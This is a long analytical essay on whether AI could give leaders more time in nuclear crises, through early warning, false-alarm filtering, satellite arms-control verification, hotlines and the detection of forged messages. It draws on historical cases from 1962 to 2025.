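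An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the starting case, an alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 15 percent, while the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1 percent. A 15 percent chance is a good reason to move a satellite or send an envoy, but not to mobilize an army. A second alarm from a system with the same error rates would raise the chance to about 77 percent if the two systems' errors were independent. Two models that read the same satellite images would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second alarm would add less.

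### The photographs of October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best example of early warning that gave leaders time to think. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. In September, American intelligence agencies judged that it was unlikely to place such missiles there. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba, and the next day analysts in Washington recognized medium-range missiles. President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October, and he and his advisers had more than six days to deliberate in private before he announced the discovery on television on the evening of 22 October.

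On the first day of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned toward bombing the missile sites. During the week they considered what might follow, including a Soviet move against West Berlin. On 21 October the general planning the air strike told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy's military chiefs still wanted to attack, but he chose a naval blockade. In a television interview that December, he said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently. Leaders seldom say so directly that time changed their decision, although Kennedy was speaking after his choice had succeeded.

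AI might have saved a day of photo analysis, but the larger delay came earlier, when officials kept U-2s away from the interior of western Cuba for about five weeks, partly because they feared that an antiaircraft missile would shoot one down. Better software could not have found the missiles during that time because there were no photographs of them to analyze.

The week was also useful because Moscow did not know what Washington had found. On 18 October Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister and did not mention the missiles. A president today might not be able to keep such a secret for six days, because private companies sell satellite images, and anyone with good change-detection software could find the missile sites and publish what they found. The technology that gives a government earlier warning could therefore also leave it less time to deliberate before the public demanded a response.

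The extra days did not correct every mistake. Kennedy's advisers still did not know that the Soviet Union had also brought short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba for use against an invasion.

### The invasion that the United States foresaw

The United States had months of warning before Russia invaded Ukraine, but the warning did not prevent the war. In October 2021 American intelligence officials told President Biden that Russia was planning a large invasion. In early November he sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin of the consequences. On 3 December the Washington Post reported an American intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. Over the next two months, the American and British governments released more intelligence, including what they described as Russian plans to stage a pretext for war. Russia invaded on 24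 February 2022, more than four months after Biden's first briefing.

Governments used some of that time well. The United States and its allies prepared sanctions and sent Ukraine anti-tank missiles. But they did not agree on what the warning meant. French and German officials could see the troops massing but doubted that Putin would order a full invasion, partly because they thought it would harm Russia too much. In January Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic. More satellite images would not have settled the argument, because everyone already accepted that the troops were there. Many American officials also misjudged the situation, wrongly expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

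The warning failed to prevent the war mainly because Putin wanted something that Ukraine and its allies would not give him. Biden had said publicly in December that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine, and Putin evidently thought he could bear the sanctions. An earlier warning might have let more weapons reach Ukraine, and perhaps that would have deterred him. As with Vienna in 1914, extra time did little to change the mind of a leader who had chosen war, though here it helped Ukraine prepare.

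### When warning comes before understanding

Early warning can also make a crisis worse. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, argues that AI can flag unusual activity in seconds but that leaders still need time to work out what it means. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether China was sending a message or rehearsing an attack.

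Phua mainly argues that leaders need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it. A government may raise its readiness because this seems a small step compared with the risk of being caught unprepared. A rival that sees the change may take it for preparation to attack and respond in turn. Each government then reacts partly to the effects of its own measures. If AI produces many more early alarms, and most are false, this could happen in disputes that would otherwise have passed unnoticed.

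Phua proposes that before acting on an alarm, leaders should ask whether the response is visible, whether they can reverse it, whether it commits them to anything, and whether it closes off later options. A leader could then order more intelligence collection at once but wait to move troops until the situation is clearer. Kennedy's six days of secret meetings would have passed this test easily, while bombing Cuba on 16 October would have failed it. The rule is most dangerous when an attack really is coming and the only useful defenses are visible, and Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too risky.

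### Striking before the launch

Early knowledge of a rival's military preparations can also tempt a leader to attack those preparations. American military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping a missile before it takes off, because that point is to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic traces the phrase to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. It now covers cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air strikes on launchers. Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected when a 2019 US government review made such attacks part of missile defense, arguing that other countries would see this as the ability to strike first.

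AI makes the problem harder because the same images can be used for both warning and targeting. If a system detects missile launchers leaving their garrison, leaders get a warning, but an air force can also use the launchers' location to attack them. The photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962 gave Kennedy time to think, but his military chiefs could also use them to choose targets.

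Supporters reply that good intelligence can just as easily show that no attack is coming. Officials at Rhombus told Politico that the company had helped calm hostilities between India and Pakistan by determining that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear escalation, although it looked like it. If true, this is what early warning should do, but the only evidence is the company's account.

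The base-rate calculation gives a stronger reason for restraint. In the starting case, a government that struck at every alarm would attack five or six countries that had no plans to attack for every one that did. A leader who understood this would wait and check, but one who also believed that waiting meant losing the war might strike despite knowing that the alarm was probably false.

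## Checking a missile warning in minutes

When missiles seem to be in flight, leaders have about half an hour, and sometimes much less, to find out whether the attack is real. That is too little time to wait for more photographs or send an envoy. Most of the evidence is American, because far more is publicly known about how the United States checks warnings than about how Russia or China does.

### From the satellite to the president

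The United States looks for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself several minutes later. Military engineers call this dual phenomenology. The sensors respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not also cause one on a radar. For example, sunlight can look like a rocket plume in infrared, but a radar will find nothing in the same place.

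Officers then discuss the data in conference calls. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the calls worked at the time. Duty officers at the main command posts began with a missile display conference. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. If its head saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined only for a missile attack conference.

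Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 display conferences on routine matters and 147 on possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. People were already stopping false alarms well before the president had to act on them, and AI would have to improve on that record.

The best public source on the modern procedure is Blair, a former nuclear launch officer. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which the table condenses. The last column is a rough estimate, not Blair's.

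| Minutes after launch | Step | What software could save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's plume | Almost nothing |
| 1 to 4 | Warning teams decide how confident they are | A minute or two |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers | A little, if calls connect faster |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president | Very little |
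| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Nothing |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates | This is the time to extend |
| 17 to 22 | Officers confirm the president's identity and send the order, and crews prepare to launch | A minute or two, at some risk |
| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Nothing |

The seven minutes Blair gives the president include time before the radars have reported. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to give the order, which is close to Lewis's lower estimate.

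Software could help warning teams decide more quickly how confident they are in a warning, which takes them about three minutes. If this took one minute and the later calls happened sooner as a result, the president would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. But software cannot slow a missile or let radar detect it over the horizon sooner, so the two extra minutes would come before the radar data arrived, when the president would know least.

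To gain time after the radars report, the military would have to speed up the steps that follow the decision. If crews could receive and carry out an order two minutes faster, the president could decide at minute 19 instead of minute 17. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recognizes this benefit but warns that a procedure with fewer steps gives people fewer chances to catch an accident or a mistaken order.

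Missiles from submarines can arrive much sooner. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) puts flight times at 8 to 35 minutes. On Blair's schedule, a missile that took eight minutes would land before the president's briefing had begun. Postol (2022) estimated that Russian radars would give the country's leaders 7 or 8 minutes of warning of an American submarine attack, a quarter to a third of what American leaders would have. Better satellites would probably help Russia more than better software would.

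### Why some experts expect AI to help

Horowitz and his colleagues argued early on that automation could give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis. It could process data quickly, help operators tell real threats from false cues, and carry orders reliably. They mostly meant older software that follows if-then rules people write. They thought machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data, was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, partly because an adversary can feed a neural network false data that it misidentifies with high confidence.

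Messmer reached a similar view in 2025. In a Washington debate that January, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI to identify missiles and calculate their flight paths faster. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, who had co-written the 2019 paper, replied that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning, though he wanted the launch decision to stay with the president.

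Agahi (2026) put more weight on accuracy. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, she described several tools that could help officers tell a real launch from a false alarm.

AI could filter out false tracks. A track is a series of detections that software joins into the path of a single object. It is false if the object is not a missile or does not exist. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. If the software works, operators will have fewer doubtful objects to examine.

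Another tool would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch, the pattern of heat it gives off, with signatures from earlier launches. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described satellites doing this, but said that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look much the same. Machine learning might be better at telling launches from these other events.

Software could also monitor the sensors for faults. A failing sensor often produces readings that are too regular, too erratic or inconsistent with those of neighboring sensors. An officer who learned of the fault at once would not have to spend several minutes wondering whether the missiles were real.

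The Pentagon wants a single system that would merge radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) is a request for proposals for this system from the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that buys commercial technology for the US military. The software would have to display new data within five seconds, and preferably within two. Bidders would also have to show where each piece of information came from.

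Five seconds is fast, but the slowest steps in Blair's timeline are telephone calls and the wait for radar. The software's main customers may be missile defense crews. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) linked the interest in such software to a shortage of interceptors, which forces crews to choose quickly what to fire at. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can go directly into an automated process or to an analyst, and only the analyst could use the saved seconds to think.

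Whoever runs these tools must choose how sensitive to make them. A system that reports every faint signal will raise many false alarms, while one that ignores faint signals may miss an attack. According to a 2011 manual for American warning crews, which Hayes examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), operators can adjust this balance but can never eliminate false reports. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists fewer missed attacks among the benefits that supporters expect. But governments would not all choose the same balance. According to Horowitz and his colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. China might therefore use better software to catch fainter signals and end up with as many false alarms as before.

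### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on an account Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at other command posts saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They declared the alarm false in under six minutes. If the missiles had been real, the nearest could have landed about two minutes later.

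Fighter jets and the president's airborne command post had taken off by then. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its readiness.

An AI tool that compared NORAD's screens with the sensor data would have found the error in seconds, saving perhaps a minute. A tool that only checked whether the attack looked realistic might have made matters worse, because the tape simulated a Soviet attack and would probably have scored high.

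The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages, which had zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Brown described the result to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw 2 missiles, then 200 and later 2,020. In less than two minutes it ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's command center saw 200 missiles, and its screens soon showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

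The officers doubted the display from the beginning, because no sensor had detected a launch and its numbers made no sense. Even so, the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real land-based missile would have arrived.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken during one of these alarms and was about to call the president when he heard that it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

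Software without AI could have caught the fault of June 1980. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending to everyone else, so it installed one. It also stopped sending test messages that looked like attack reports with the numbers set to zero, and it added programs to check that outgoing messages matched the original data. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, judged that changes like these should prevent a repeat. Engineers had earlier installed an automatic software check after the fault on 3 June, but it did not stop the same fault on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

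In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to make his report before ground radars could check the warning. The computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence, and a large red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike." Petrov put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent. He reported a malfunction, partly because the system was new and partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

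A modern signature-matching tool might have recognized the sunlight if its training data included similar reflections, but a new satellite system would have recorded few of them. A tool that looked for broken sensors might have found nothing wrong, because the satellite had detected real light. Horowitz and his colleagues suggest a simpler improvement. The screen could have shown "flash," which was all the satellite had measured, and left Petrov to work out what it meant. He would have needed a little longer to interpret it, but he would not have had to dispute what looked like a firm conclusion from the computer.

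On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could be meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. Postol later estimated that radar warning of a submarine attack would have left Yeltsin 7 or 8 minutes. The crews kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Russian officers took the threat.

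Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Software that checked each new track against a list of planned launches would have helped more here than in any of the other three cases, although a clerk could have made the same check by telephone. Without the notice, a signature-matching tool might have made the alarm worse, because it would have been designed to detect the missile that this rocket most resembled.

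### An adviser that argues against the alarm

Sankaran doubts that AI can make the American warning system much faster, because it is already highly automated. He is more concerned about the pressure on the people who use it. Citing the physicist Richard Garwin, he notes that by the time a warning reaches the president, there may be little left to do except endorse the sensor data. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack is happening and present it to frightened decision-makers. It would learn from past false alarms and use evidence besides sensor data. Petrov did something like this by himself, through what he described as a gut feeling.

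Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. An algorithm that learned only from these cases could get them all right by labeling every warning false, but it would then miss a real attack. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and the Defense Innovation Unit favors bidders who can generate such data. But a simulation depends on its designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave. Petrov's belief that nobody would attack with only five missiles was also a guess. If an adviser applied it as a rule, an enemy who found out could exploit it by launching only five missiles at first.

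Scharre's objection about the lack of data is much stronger against an algorithm that judges whether an attack is under way than against one that recognizes missiles. Real missile launches are common. Hayes cites 6 to 20 on a quiet shift at the Colorado base that handles the satellite data, and some recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. Software can learn from these what a missile looks like, but not what the start of a nuclear war looks like. Scharre adds that a system that judges attacks could perform well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after people had learned to trust it.

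Political evidence can also be biased by the people who supply it. In the Cold War, the KGB built a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and alert Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and his colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's results made the leaders more afraid. An adviser designed to calm leaders could wrongly reassure them if officials left out facts that pointed to an attack.

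The proposal looks more useful if the algorithm gives reasons instead of a verdict. If it reports only that a warning is 90 percent likely to be false, a leader cannot check that figure and may simply defer to it. An officer could quickly check a report that the missiles should have been visible to a particular radar for the past two minutes but that the radar has detected nothing. In 1980, the algorithm could have reported that two command posts were showing different numbers of missiles. It could give reasons like these without any information about nuclear war.

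A government would still have to decide how far to trust such advice. The United States could risk waiting because of its submarines, but a country that feared losing its whole arsenal would find the same advice much harder to follow.

### When both sensors depend on one program

Two independent sensors give strong protection against false alarms because they seldom make a mistake at the same time. If a satellite and a radar each wrongly report an attack in one of every 1,000 suspicious events, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in one of every million events.

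Now suppose that the military runs both channels through the same AI program, and that a fault in the program makes both wrong in one of every 10,000 events:

chance that both are wrong = 0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000101

With shared software, the chance of a joint false alarm is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times higher than with separate channels. The error rates are illustrative, but the number of warnings can be estimated from 1979 and 1980, when officers evaluated about 98 possible threats a year. At that rate, separate channels would produce a joint false alarm about once in 10,000 years, and channels with shared software about once a century.

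Better sensors would hardly help. Even if both channels became ten times more accurate, they would still be wrong together about once in 10,000 events, because the program causes nearly all of their joint errors. An engineer who tested the satellite and radar channels separately would see both improve and could easily miss the new danger.

A shared fault could be an ordinary bug or a gap in the training data. An adversary could also deliberately mislead both channels at once by corrupting the data they learned from. Hayes found that the American system for warning troops about short-range missiles already uses some of the same satellites and ground stations as the system that warns the president. Crews in the short-range system accept more false reports in return for speed. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a warning, but in a crisis the site commander may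 reduce this to one.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and making sure the warning system can still work without any of them. This would help against bugs and bad data. It would help less with judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, because nobody has a real example to train them on, and the different datasets might all come from similar simulations.

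A cheaper safeguard is to keep a direct line from each sensor to the command posts, so that officers can see the original data next to the software's combined picture. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the two before alerting bomber crews. In November 1979, officers caught a false alarm caused by a training tape within a minute because they had satellite and radar reports that had not passed through NORAD's computer.

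## Verification and communication between rivals

Officers stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing one American instrument with another. A rival government can supply evidence that instruments can't, for example by leaving its bombers unarmed in plain view or explaining a movement that looks threatening. This evidence is most useful in a crisis that lasts for days. It cannot rule out a launch in the next ten minutes, because many land-based missiles are always ready to fire and need no visible preparation.

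### How one side could check on the other

American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' deployed nuclear weapons, until the COVID-19 pandemic halted the visits in March 2020. They never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, and the United States apparently never replied.

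*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes using satellites instead of inspectors to count weapons in peacetime. Much of the plan could also help show whether a country was preparing to attack.

Each side would first declare where it keeps its bombers, mobile launchers and warheads, and promise not to hide them from satellites. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would pass over the declared bases. An algorithm would count the aircraft in each radar image, sort them by type and mark anything that had moved since the last pass. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to photograph the bombers in enough detail to show the codes painted on them. Human analysts would compare the codes with the declarations, and their government would raise any mismatch in a joint commission.

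In a crisis, warhead storage sites may be the best place to look for signs of a coming bomber attack. American and Russian bombers do not carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so crews would first have to fetch the weapons by truck. Radar can detect the trucks' tracks even after they have left, because it measures the distance to the ground precisely enough that two passes no longer match where a vehicle has disturbed the surface. Morić and Korda suggest that the country being monitored could make the tracks clearer by covering access roads with compacted sand, and could put concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors. Crews would need heavy equipment to move the blocks, which would give the other side more time to notice.

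Suppose that on Monday night the software marks fresh tracks at a store. An analyst confirms them by morning, and the government asks its rival for an explanation. The rival replies that workers are repairing a roof, and leaves the bombers at the nearby base uncovered for the noon satellite pass. The exchange takes less than a day and gives both governments a reason to wait.

A rival's refusal to explain is harder to interpret. Morić and Korda consider it a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. That is reasonable in peacetime, but a government that fears an attack also has good reason to hide its bombers. It may send its mobile launchers into the forest to protect them, which looks much like preparing to use them.

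The satellites must also pass often enough. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading a large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours, so a satellite that passed once a day could miss the whole operation. *Near--Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses almost daily commercial images to find areas burned in Sudan's war. That is often enough to document attacks, but a government in a nuclear crisis would want several images a day.

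### How often the software would be wrong

Some of the best evidence on speed dates from 2017, when Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used software to help analysts search about 90,000 square kilometers of China for antiaircraft missile sites. The software cut the search from 60 hours to 42 minutes, with about the same 90 percent accuracy as a purely visual search. But missile sites are easier to find because they have a distinctive layout and do not move. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, software has long been able to spot ships, aircraft and railcars, but there was no automatic way to solve the harder problem of telling whether a site was making nuclear weapons.

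Newer AI agents can plan and carry out a whole analysis of satellite images, but they often misinterpret what they see. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested such agents on four decades of civilian images and examined 141 of their wrong conclusions. In 42 cases, the largest group, the agent made an error in the analysis itself, such as misjudging the type or cause of a change. In another 23, it had too few images or filled the gaps with assumptions. These figures cover only the failures, so they don't show how often the agents fail. Both kinds of mistake would matter in a crisis, when analysts need to know why trucks have moved but may have few images because clouds or darkness can hide a base for days.

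A good score in ordinary tests may be a poor guide to how well an AI system would work in arms control. Martindale, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and his co-authors write that developers usually test a system on a random sample of the data they have. In arms control, the data are sparse, the important events are rare and a mistake can have very serious consequences. Scharre's worry about missile warning also applies here because, as Messmer notes, peacetime data differ from crisis data.

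Even modest error rates would produce unnecessary queries. Suppose a government watches 40 bases, with one image of each a day, through a crisis that lasts 13 days. If the software raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the images, analysts will receive about five:

40 × 13 × 0.01 = 5.2

If the analysts catch nine out of ten of these errors, the government still has a 41 percent chance of sending its rival at least one mistaken query. The mistake does little harm if the government politely asks for an explanation, but it could be dangerous if the government accuses its rival on television.

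The designers of any such system must also decide how many weapons it must be able to detect, with what probability, and over what period. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) lists these choices and presents a design that aims for a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead in a constellation of satellites. In a crisis, the period is the hardest to choose, because a system that takes a month to reach 90 percent is no use to a leader who must decide within days.

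### What a rival learns while checking

Governments often refuse to let a rival inspect their weapons, even when they have no violations to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a government would expect to be caught cheating, but not so much that its rival would gain a military advantage. For some weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

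After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide, but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes a similar fear among American defense officials, who once worried that letting foreigners inspect American spacecraft would expose the country's new spy satellites.

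Coe and Vaynman express the problem in a model in which one state is tempted to arm in secret and another monitors it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep to a deal when:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the state gains by arming successfully rather than getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a state that cheats expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

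Closer monitoring raises τ, but it can also improve the monitor's chances in a war. The monitor then has more to gain from breaking the deal, so less of S is left to reward the other side for complying. The table uses invented numbers (λ = 0.1, G = 100 and k = 1), so a cheat must expect to lose at least 9.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection (τ) | Value left to reward compliance (S) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
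|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 30% | 20 | 7.4 | No |
| Intrusive inspections | 90% | 9 | 8.2 | No |
| A narrow yes-or-no check | 60% | 18 | 11.5 | Yes |

The third row shows how AI could help. Inspectors under an earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they identified the missile without taking it apart, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI could also limit what other checks reveal. A camera in a hangar might report only whether the bombers were armed, without sharing the images. Chinese scientists have reportedly built an AI system to tell real warheads from decoys (Donlon, 2025, *China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys*).

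The trade-off also disappears when a state can see what it needs without its rival's permission. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how independent researchers found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021 using satellite images. An agreement that relied on such images would expose nothing that China's rivals could not already see.

AI makes the trade-off worse when it finds forces that depend on hiding. Mobile launchers survive because an enemy does not know where they are. Morić and Korda suggest marking launchers at their base and letting the host remove the marks when they leave on patrol. This would let a rival count the launchers without following them. But the rival would also collect thousands of clear pictures, and could use these to train software that finds launchers in the forest. A country with few launchers has more to lose from this. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed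 Arms Control Negotiations* makes the same point about South Asia and the Middle East, where monitoring would be harder to combine with security because the forces are relatively small.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an honest state. AI software would make both errors, so a deal that used it would need a way to withdraw an accusation before anyone acted on it.

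### The slow letters of October 1962

Once American photographs had shown the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to settle the crisis largely by letter. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long private message offering a way out. His officials delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, but the last part reached the State Department at about 9 p.m., some eleven hours later. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second message with tougher terms. Communication was also slow for Soviet diplomats in Washington, whose ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

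The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which opened on 30 August and used teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Text left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters, and it gave leaders time to think before they replied.

Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a major crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. Soviet radar could have detected the American aircraft flying toward the ship, but not their purpose. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

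AI could have shortened the delay in 1962. Embassy staff had to translate Khrushchev's letter, encode it and send it in sections. Software could now draft a translation in seconds, though a person would still need to check the dangerous words. On 10 June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned over the hotline that his country might take necessary actions, "including military." Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington and quickly confirmed that the word "military" was in the Russian text.

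Drafting messages with AI might remove evidence that the recipient needs. Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev had written the letter of 26 October himself, because it was emotional and rambling, and this helped persuade some of them that he wanted a settlement. The next day's message read like the work of a committee. If software had polished both messages, the Americans would have learned less about Khrushchev.

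AI mediation has some experimental support, though not from diplomacy. In 2024 Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system that reads people's opinions on a political question and writes a statement the whole group might accept. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Discussion also left the groups less divided.

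A 56 percent preference is a modest lead. The participants also had little reason to lie about what they wanted, while governments often have one. A mediator for two governments would have to learn what each was secretly willing to concede, and neither would tell that to a system its rival might be able to read. AI could more easily help by comparing proposals the governments have already exchanged. In July 1914, software could have shown at once how closely the Kaiser's compromise matched Grey's.

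### Forgeries and the time they take

A forged message can waste the time that better verification saves. If software shortens a check of satellite images from six hours to one, but officials then spend eight hours finding out whether a recording is genuine, leaders have three hours less than before. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that a government could release a fake image even if it knew analysts would expose it, because leaders might have to decide first. A government might also be unable to expose a fake in public without revealing what its own satellites can see.

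Governments could use a rival's fake evidence to cast doubt on its genuine evidence long before AI. In April 1961, while a force trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was attacking Cuba, the American ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, showed a photograph of a plane whose pilot had supposedly defected from the Cuban air force. Stevenson did not know that the CIA had painted the plane to look Cuban. Reporters noticed that it had a metal nose, while Cuba's planes had clear plastic ones. Eighteen months later, when Stevenson showed genuine photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Soviet ambassador brought up the fake.

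A false message has also led a nuclear-armed country to raise its readiness. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Mukherjee had not made the call, but Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. Condoleezza Rice, then the American secretary of state, writes in her memoir that she tried several times to reach Mukherjee before he called back and denied that India was about to attack. Some Pakistani officials still insisted that the call had come from a number at India's foreign ministry.

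Forgers now use AI as well. On 16 March 2022, hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It failed quickly. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, the head did not match the body, and Zelensky soon posted a denial. In September 2024, someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, held a video call with Senator Benjamin Cardin. The image and voice were convincing, but Cardin ended the call after the caller pressed him with odd political questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. In June 2025, an impostor used an AI copy of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact three foreign ministers. The State Department said the attempts had failed.

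In the Zelensky, Cardin and Mumbai cases, a person who knew the speaker or the facts did more to expose the forgery than any forensic software. A working hotline may be the best defense, since a leader can use it to ask the supposed speaker directly. That takes minutes if the speaker is available and much longer if he is traveling, as Rice found. These cases include only forgeries that were detected, so they may make detection look easier than it is.

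Digital signatures would help verify images. A satellite or camera can sign each picture, and a computer can then confirm almost instantly that nobody has altered the file since. The signature shows which device signed the file, but not whether the scene was real or whether someone had stolen the device's key, and people would still need time to settle those questions. The 2008 call shows the danger of trusting such proof too much, because the telephone number seemed to confirm that the caller was genuine.

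### Building a tool that both sides would believe

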